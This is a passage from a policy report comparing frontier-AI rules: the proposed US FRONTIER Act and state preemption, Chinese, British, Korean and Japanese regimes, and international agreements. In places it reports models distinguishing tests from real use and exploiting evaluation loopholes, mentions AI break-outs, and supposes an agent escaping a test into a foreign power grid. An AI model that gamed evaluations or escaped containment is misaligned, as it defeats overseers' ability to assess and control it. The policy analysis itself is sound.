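| State rules displaced | Those specifically regulating AI model development | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Those less protective than the federal bill |
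| Duration | Three years | No end date | Not known until the text appears |

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives divides developers into three tiers by training compute, revenue and spending on AI. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
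- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Under Secretary, and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows the framework.
- A very large developer must also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

Most of the first two tiers comes from the state laws. One difference is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the law with whatever promises it chose.

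The third tier goes further than any state law. The verifier must assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether it is adequate.

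This comparison would be hard to make. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, which faster drug research might outweigh. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. No existing test can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities. The bill also does not specify how to value the benefits or whether benefits to customers can offset a risk to everyone else.

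A developer that denies a verifier access or misrepresents its response would face fines, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrective action. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. SB 53 does not specify how to count a continuing violation.

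Verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity would also protect careless verifiers, so the main deterrent would be the Under Secretary's power to revoke their licences.

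### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power resembles the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model, but it would clearly cover development and internal use as well as release. A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours.

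The Secretary first issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. Suppose the company receives the order on 1 March. It has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April, 45 days after the company received it, unless a final order replaces it first. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

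Courts generally could not review the provisional order until there was a final one, although a company could still argue that the law was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose six weeks of sales without a judge examining the evidence. If the Secretary let the order expire, no court would ordinarily review it at all. The bill limits this power by barring a second provisional order on substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

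Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison makes the definition of "imminent" important. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. On a literal reading, a risk that exists today qualifies even if the harm may be years away. A company would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless.

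The section would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other authority to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could not use emergency powers under an older statute for this purpose unless that statute expressly referred to the section.

### What section 9(b) would do to state laws

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the provision's targets.

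The word "new" could refer to obligations beyond the federal ones or to obligations that a state adopts after the federal law passes. SB 53 would survive under the second reading because it already exists. The first reading is more likely, since the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors' summary lists existing statutes.

The clause also applies to more companies than the bill's duties do. The duties begin at 10^26 operations, but section 9 defines a developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, apart from one that only deploys it. If a company trained a dangerous model just below the threshold, the company would have no duties under the bill, and no state could require it to disclose the model's catastrophic risks. This gap would grow if the Under Secretary raised the threshold.

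Unless Congress changes the bill's timing, existing state duties could also end months before federal ones replace them. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the incident-reporting system.

States would keep their generally applicable laws. California could probably continue its consumer-protection and public-nuisance case against OpenAI, except for any claim that depended on a breach of SB 53. States could also protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because the clause concerns disclosures by developers rather than by their employees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves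 on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Trahan's change to a floor

Trahan's November outline would replace section 9(b) with floor preemption. Under this approach, state laws more protective than the federal bill would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

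It can be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. For example, a state might require an audit every two years in which experts attack the model, while the federal law requires a yearly review of the company's records. The state's audits are less frequent but more thorough. If the final text does not name someone to settle such cases, developers and states will have to settle them in court, one provision at a time.

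### What the elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January, they will control the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Section 9(b) now has little chance of returning unchanged.

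The majorities are still too small to pass a law over Republican opposition. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require up to 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate. A bill with a strict floor may therefore pass the House but not the Senate. Crowell & Moring also expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

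What voters want is less clear. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two issues, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than biological weapons.

The elections also make new state laws more likely. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations on 18 November for safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency responses.

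Two rival federal bills would impose more direct limits on developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

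Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the outline would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. The outline also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Neither plan depends on cancelling state laws, so a Congress that wanted to act quickly could leave preemption out.

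### One national rule or many state rules?

Supporters of a national rule argue that AI risks cross state borders and that companies should not have to follow 50 different laws. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan add that a bipartisan law is more likely to survive changes of government. OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), this means turning the state frontier laws into federal law and then preempting the states.

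In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, would come from extra tax revenue that he attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA supplied these assumptions itself.

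Even if the estimate were right, preempting the three frontier laws under section 9(b) would produce only a small part of the saving, particularly since the three are so similar. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and only a few of them concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. At the panel Keith covered, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is a stronger argument against conflicting rules on age verification, which he also mentioned, than against laws that apply only above 10^26 operations.

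Supporters of state action point out that states have passed laws while Congress has not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different approaches for Congress to copy. The FRONTIER Act supports his argument, because its sponsors took much of the text from state laws. States can also respond sooner to a new danger, and Fiefia says "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

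The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 divides responsibility in a broadly similar way. The remaining dispute is whether states should be able to go further on catastrophic risk if the federal rules prove too weak.

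For now, a federal floor is the safer choice. Differences among state rules have so far cost frontier developers little, while a federal ceiling would remove duties that already apply and rely on an agency that does not yet exist. The argument for a ceiling would be stronger if that agency were already operating and state laws imposed incompatible demands. New York's power to add reporting requirements and California's plans for further legislation could make such conflicts more likely. Congress could prepare for them by starting with a floor and preempting a stricter state rule only once federal duties on the same subject were in force and at least as protective.

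## What do China, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan require?

All four countries make their AI rules mainly at the national level, so none has a dispute like the one between Congress and the US states. China is the only one that requires developers to complete an official procedure before offering a chatbot to the public. South Korea has safety duties for the largest models but has postponed most enforcement. The United Kingdom and Japan rely on companies to cooperate.

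### China: assessment and filing

Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the country's generative AI measures with six other central regulators on 10 July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover a developer that runs its own public chatbot, but not one that only researches a model or uses it internally.

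China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which AGORA reproduces in an unofficial English translation, require providers to use lawfully sourced training data and take responsibility for what their services generate. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, these include general-purpose chatbots.

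The developer carries out the assessment itself, guided by a national standard. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the standard grew out of a technical document of February 2024. That document set numerical tests:

- A developer may not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of the content it checks there is illegal or harmful.
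- At least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including threats to the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample of permissible questions, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

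The last test stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. A model could still give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and pass.

The developer sends its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office, which can also test the service. Chinese law calls this a filing rather than a licence, but a company that is required to file cannot lawfully launch without a completed filing. The CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. A large industry can therefore exist under prior review, although the total does not show how many applications failed or how long applications took.

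The measures allow regulators to issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Fines come from other statutes, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations.

In China, separate labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. Providers must add a visible label to AI-generated content that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms must check for these labels when users upload content.

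### New Chinese rules in 2026

IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that the earlier regulations concentrated on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on ethics, AI agents or chatbots that imitate people. Regulators have begun to fill these gaps. According to Latham & Watkins, measures of 20 March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work. Outside experts must also review some high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health. These measures could affect a developer earlier than the 2023 rules do, because they apply to AI activities, not only to public services.

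The CAC and four other authorities then issued rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. IAPP describes concerns about emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among children and older people. A December 2025 draft would have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a security assessment for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and users' rights among the final rules' aims.

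### Content and severe risk under Chinese rules

China controls content much more tightly than it controls severe risks from a model's capabilities. The state sets the content tests and can keep a service off the market. The main document on severe risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and updated a year later. The updated version covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

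If a Chinese developer finds that its new model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus, the content rules offer some protection because the chatbot should refuse a direct request for instructions. But a refusal test does not measure how much the model would help someone who disguises the request. The test is also little help once a developer publishes the model's weights, and the 2023 measures do not clearly treat publishing weights as offering a service.

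This gap matters to other countries. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, whose low cost and easy access will probably speed up their adoption worldwide. Voluntary promises have not filled the gap so far, since Zhu's collection contains no safety framework from Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the original signatories in Seoul.

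### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The UK has no statute on frontier models. Its general laws on data protection, computer misuse and online safety apply to AI companies, but none requires a developer to assess catastrophic risk. The government relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI examines models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

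Cooperation can give AISI early access to models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

By September that access was less secure. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a letter in which AISI said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The article also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked access for all foreign testers. British ministers have not confirmed a general loss of access.

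On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law could require companies to submit models they want to sell in the UK, but it could not stop the US government from restricting what they share abroad. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might release its model elsewhere.

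### The British government's plans

The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that Sobel's bill would ban superintelligent AI, which it defines as a system capable of seriously damaging the UK's security. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict precursors to such systems. Few bills of this kind become law without government support.

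Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI bill that month. Narayan (2026) told the Commons business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

On 19 October ministers moved to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the government's new clause much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. How much it adds to developers' obligations will depend on the secondary legislation.

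When Narayan outlined the plans on 12 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She also warned that incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as operators of essential services, and not to the company whose model carried it out. Under that arrangement, after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the government would hear from the company that was attacked but would have no right to an account from the model's developer.

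### The parliamentary committee's call for a bill

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in British safeguards. These include no limits on acceptable risk, no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers assured MPs they would not release unsafe models, although each company still applies its own threshold.

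The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. This would be stricter than California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, which largely let developers choose their own risk thresholds. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, block a release or suspend a service.

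If AISI stays separate from the regulator, developers may share early test results more freely with its scientists, who cannot punish them. But the regulator would need its own experts, or it would depend on AISI to interpret every safety case. The regulator's reach would also be limited because, as the committee points out, most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction.

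Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, citing a letter from AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as saying that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and has asked developers to be transparent and work with AISI on new standards. He did not announce a bill, so developers could still refuse these requests in early December.

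### South Korea: safety duties with little enforcement

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law into three tracks, one of which sets safety requirements for frontier models. For models that meet the 10^26 FLOP test and the decree's other criteria, Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The company must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but it does not have to publish them.

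Any company that offers a generative AI service, whatever the model's size, must also tell users in advance that the service uses AI and label the service's output.

The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That is 0.003% of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won. Companies can be fined for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required domestic representative or disobeying the ministry's orders, but not directly for breaching the safety duties. A frontier developer that skipped its risk assessment could therefore be fined only if it then disobeyed a ministry order to do the assessment.

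The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is deferring investigations and these fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The deferral will therefore end in late January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry has opened a help desk and issued guidelines, including one on the safety of advanced AI. According to IAPP, official documents describe the delay's effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

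A grace period makes sense for a start-up that is unsure whether its product counts as high-impact. It is harder to justify for frontier developers, which generally have safety teams already and have often published safety frameworks. The ministry could have kept the grace period for smaller businesses and required the largest developers to submit risk assessments from the first day.

### Japan: cooperation and guidance

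Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to the OECD. It mostly directs public bodies to support AI (government English text, Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). For example, it directs the national government to expand access to computing facilities and datasets, train specialists and adopt AI in its own offices. The prime minister chairs a headquarters that coordinates this work, and all other cabinet ministers are members.

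Articles 7 and 16 matter most to a developer. Under Article 7, businesses that develop or provide AI products "must cooperate" with government measures. Under Article 16, the government must study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. The act also requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. It contains no fines, no duty to test a model and no power to stop a release. It names crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as dangers, but does not mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control.

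The government can still publicly pressure a company. In January 2026 it asked X to prevent the Grok chatbot from producing sexual images of real people. A request can be enough when the fix is cheap and the company wants to protect its reputation, as with the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the law an "innovation-first" blueprint. That description fits the text, which treats AI as a foundation of Japan's economy and national security and aims to keep the ability to develop AI within the country. The act also requires the government to review how the law is working and take further measures if needed, so Japan could add binding duties later.

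### How the four approaches compare

| | Approval before release | Published safety documents | State testing | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Assessment and filing for most public chatbots | No general duty to publish a framework for severe risk | The CAC can test a service during filing | Corrective orders, suspension, and fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom | None | No duty | AISI, if the developer agrees | None specific to frontier models |
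| South Korea | None | No duty; results of safety work go to the ministry | No compulsory test before release | Up to 30 million won, mostly deferred until at least January 2027 |
| Japan | None | No duty | No compulsory test before release | None under the AI Promotion Act |

China has the most power over what reaches its public, but outsiders learn little about the risks its developers find. British testers can find dangerous abilities that a content test would miss, but only if the developer grants access. South Korea's safety duties most resemble those in the American state laws, but Koreans have no right to see what a company sends the ministry, whereas Californians can read a large developer's framework. Japan's approach burdens developers least and is easy to adapt, but the government cannot compel a company that refuses its advice.

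None of the four countries has a rule specifically for pausing a dangerous training run. The British committee's proposed regulator would have the power to pause one, and would need it to deal with break-outs like those in July.

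## What do international agreements add?

A model trained in one country can cause harm in any other, and national laws work poorly when the developer is abroad. International agreements could help by giving governments common evidence and testing methods, comparable reports from companies, and duties to each other. So far governments have made the most progress on evidence. Company reports are hard to compare, and the main treaty on AI is not yet in force.

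### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Much of this work grew out of four summits. Their texts are all non-binding, but the signatories and subjects changed considerably.

| Summit | Main text and signatories | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Governments warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier models and agreed to study it together |
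| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration by 10 countries and the EU; ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU, without China | Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries, including China but not the US or the UK | Little; mainly access, sustainability and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China | Little; mainly access, growth and voluntary cooperation |

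The ministers in Seoul wanted proposals on risk thresholds in time for Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. Britain refused to sign the statement, partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security. In Seoul, the companies promised to halt dangerous models in extreme cases, but their promises in New Delhi were to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

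Some governments would not call this a retreat. In a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. Better tests in Swahili or Telugu would protect people developers have often neglected, but they would not stop the release of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

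### Shared evidence

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular scientific report on AI. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. A panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, but the writers decided what to include. Governments therefore had no veto over the text, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The nominating countries named in the report include China and India but not the United States. Researchers at American universities and companies did, however, help write and review it.

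The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations. This affects the EU's Code of Practice, the American state laws and the companies' own frameworks, which all depend on test results.

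The report is less informative about whether regulation works. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. In February 2026, however, it was too early to assess the results, because California's SB 53 had been in effect for only a month and the European Commission could not yet fine model providers.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. According to this edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The team published two shorter updates in late 2025 to keep up. Even so, the break-ins of July 2026 came only five months after the full report.

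In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second scientific body, a panel of 40 independent experts who will publish a yearly report on non-military AI. It also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

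The two reports could easily duplicate each other, so Bengio and colleagues limited theirs to risks at the frontier and left out subjects such as bias and copyright. The UN panel's advantage is that nearly every country had a say in creating it. China prefers this route, and its foreign ministry told Xinhua that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). But the panel cannot set rules, and American opposition makes it less likely to influence the US government, which oversees most leading developers.

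### Shared testing methods

Government testing institutes launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

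The members' first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, false answers and performance in several languages. The second tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. A third, in July 2025, examined whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

These exercises were mainly about how to test, which matters because small differences in method can change a result completely. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a simulated network each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 10%. If another allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the expected rate is:

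1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The same model might pass a safety threshold in one country and fail it in another. A common testing method would prevent this and make it harder for a developer to quote whichever government's result looks better.

The network's main limitation is that it has no right to examine unreleased models, which each institute can see only under its own arrangements. The first two exercises avoided this problem by using models with published weights. If the White House did block foreign testers from new American models in 2026, as the press reported, shared methods would be of little use for the models that most need testing.

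### Company reports under the G7 code

In October 2023, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process. It lists 11 actions, such as assessing risks, reporting incidents and investing in security. The G7 had no way to check whether companies followed the code, so in 2024 it asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to design one. A G7 summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), describes the task as monitoring the code's voluntary application.

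The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework on 7 February 2025. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, companies fill in a questionnaire covering:

- how they identify risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- ways of marking AI-generated content
- research on AI safety
- how their work advances human and global interests

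The OECD publishes the answers but does not certify or endorse them.

Thirteen companies promised at the launch to take part. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists seven Japanese companies, including Fujitsu and NTT, and six American ones, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It does not list Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Nineteen organisations published the first set of reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The Mexican university UDLAP puts the total at 24 by late 2025, but its account misdates another event, so the figure is only approximate.

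*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses reports from 20 organisations for the OECD. Many of the organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. Nobody checked these descriptions against the companies' internal records.

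The reports are also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributes their wide variation partly to the unstructured questionnaire. For example, two companies could both write that outside experts attack their models before release. One may have given ten experts six weeks and the other two experts an afternoon, but neither has to include such details.

Companies may still benefit from preparing a report. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) found that doing so was valuable inside the company as well as outside it. A team that has to explain who can halt a release may discover that the company has not decided this.

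The OECD has since simplified the framework. IT-Online reports that the new version should particularly help small and medium-sized firms, and that it covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. Reports received by 1 September 2026 will feed into the next analysis, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. These changes will probably bring in more reports. But a shorter form designed for small firms may give the public less information about frontier developers, which have the resources to answer harder questions.

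### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The convention requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce risks. It creates no fines for companies. Governments would report to a conference of the countries that have joined.

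The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 members as signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature stands for France, Germany and Italy.

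The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts toward the five, but the EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last required ratification came on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

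Even then it might change little for developers. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. The declarations made so far illustrate the range:

- The EU will apply the obligations to companies through the AI Act.
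- Norway will apply them to companies directly.
- Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures.

A developer that already complies with the AI Act therefore takes on no obvious new duty in the EU. The convention also excludes national defence, as well as research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face meets this condition, but the argument would be easier to make if the victim were a hospital or an election office.

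The convention may add the most in countries with no AI law of their own. A government that ratifies it must set up some system of risk management and would find it harder to abandon that system later. The United States signed under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify while President Trump opposes international rules.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have begun to discuss AI but have agreed on very little. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 and 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are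 almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and help stop the agent. But the US government would first have to know about the escape, and no federal statute requires a frontier developer to report one.

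The governments have not published the details that would make such a warning useful. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash.

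Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next meeting to go further. On 10 November he said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. Neither appears to have published an account of the meeting by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place.

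Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, either government can later give its own version of what it promised. The understanding also covers military decisions, not the companies that train general-purpose models.

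### Do soft agreements lead to binding ones?

Supporters of non-binding agreements see them as a first step toward law. Governments can agree on them quickly, try them out and then legislate the parts that work. Some evidence supports this. The OECD's definition of an AI system began in a non-binding recommendation, and both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention now use nearly the same wording. California and the EU also gave a legal role to the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

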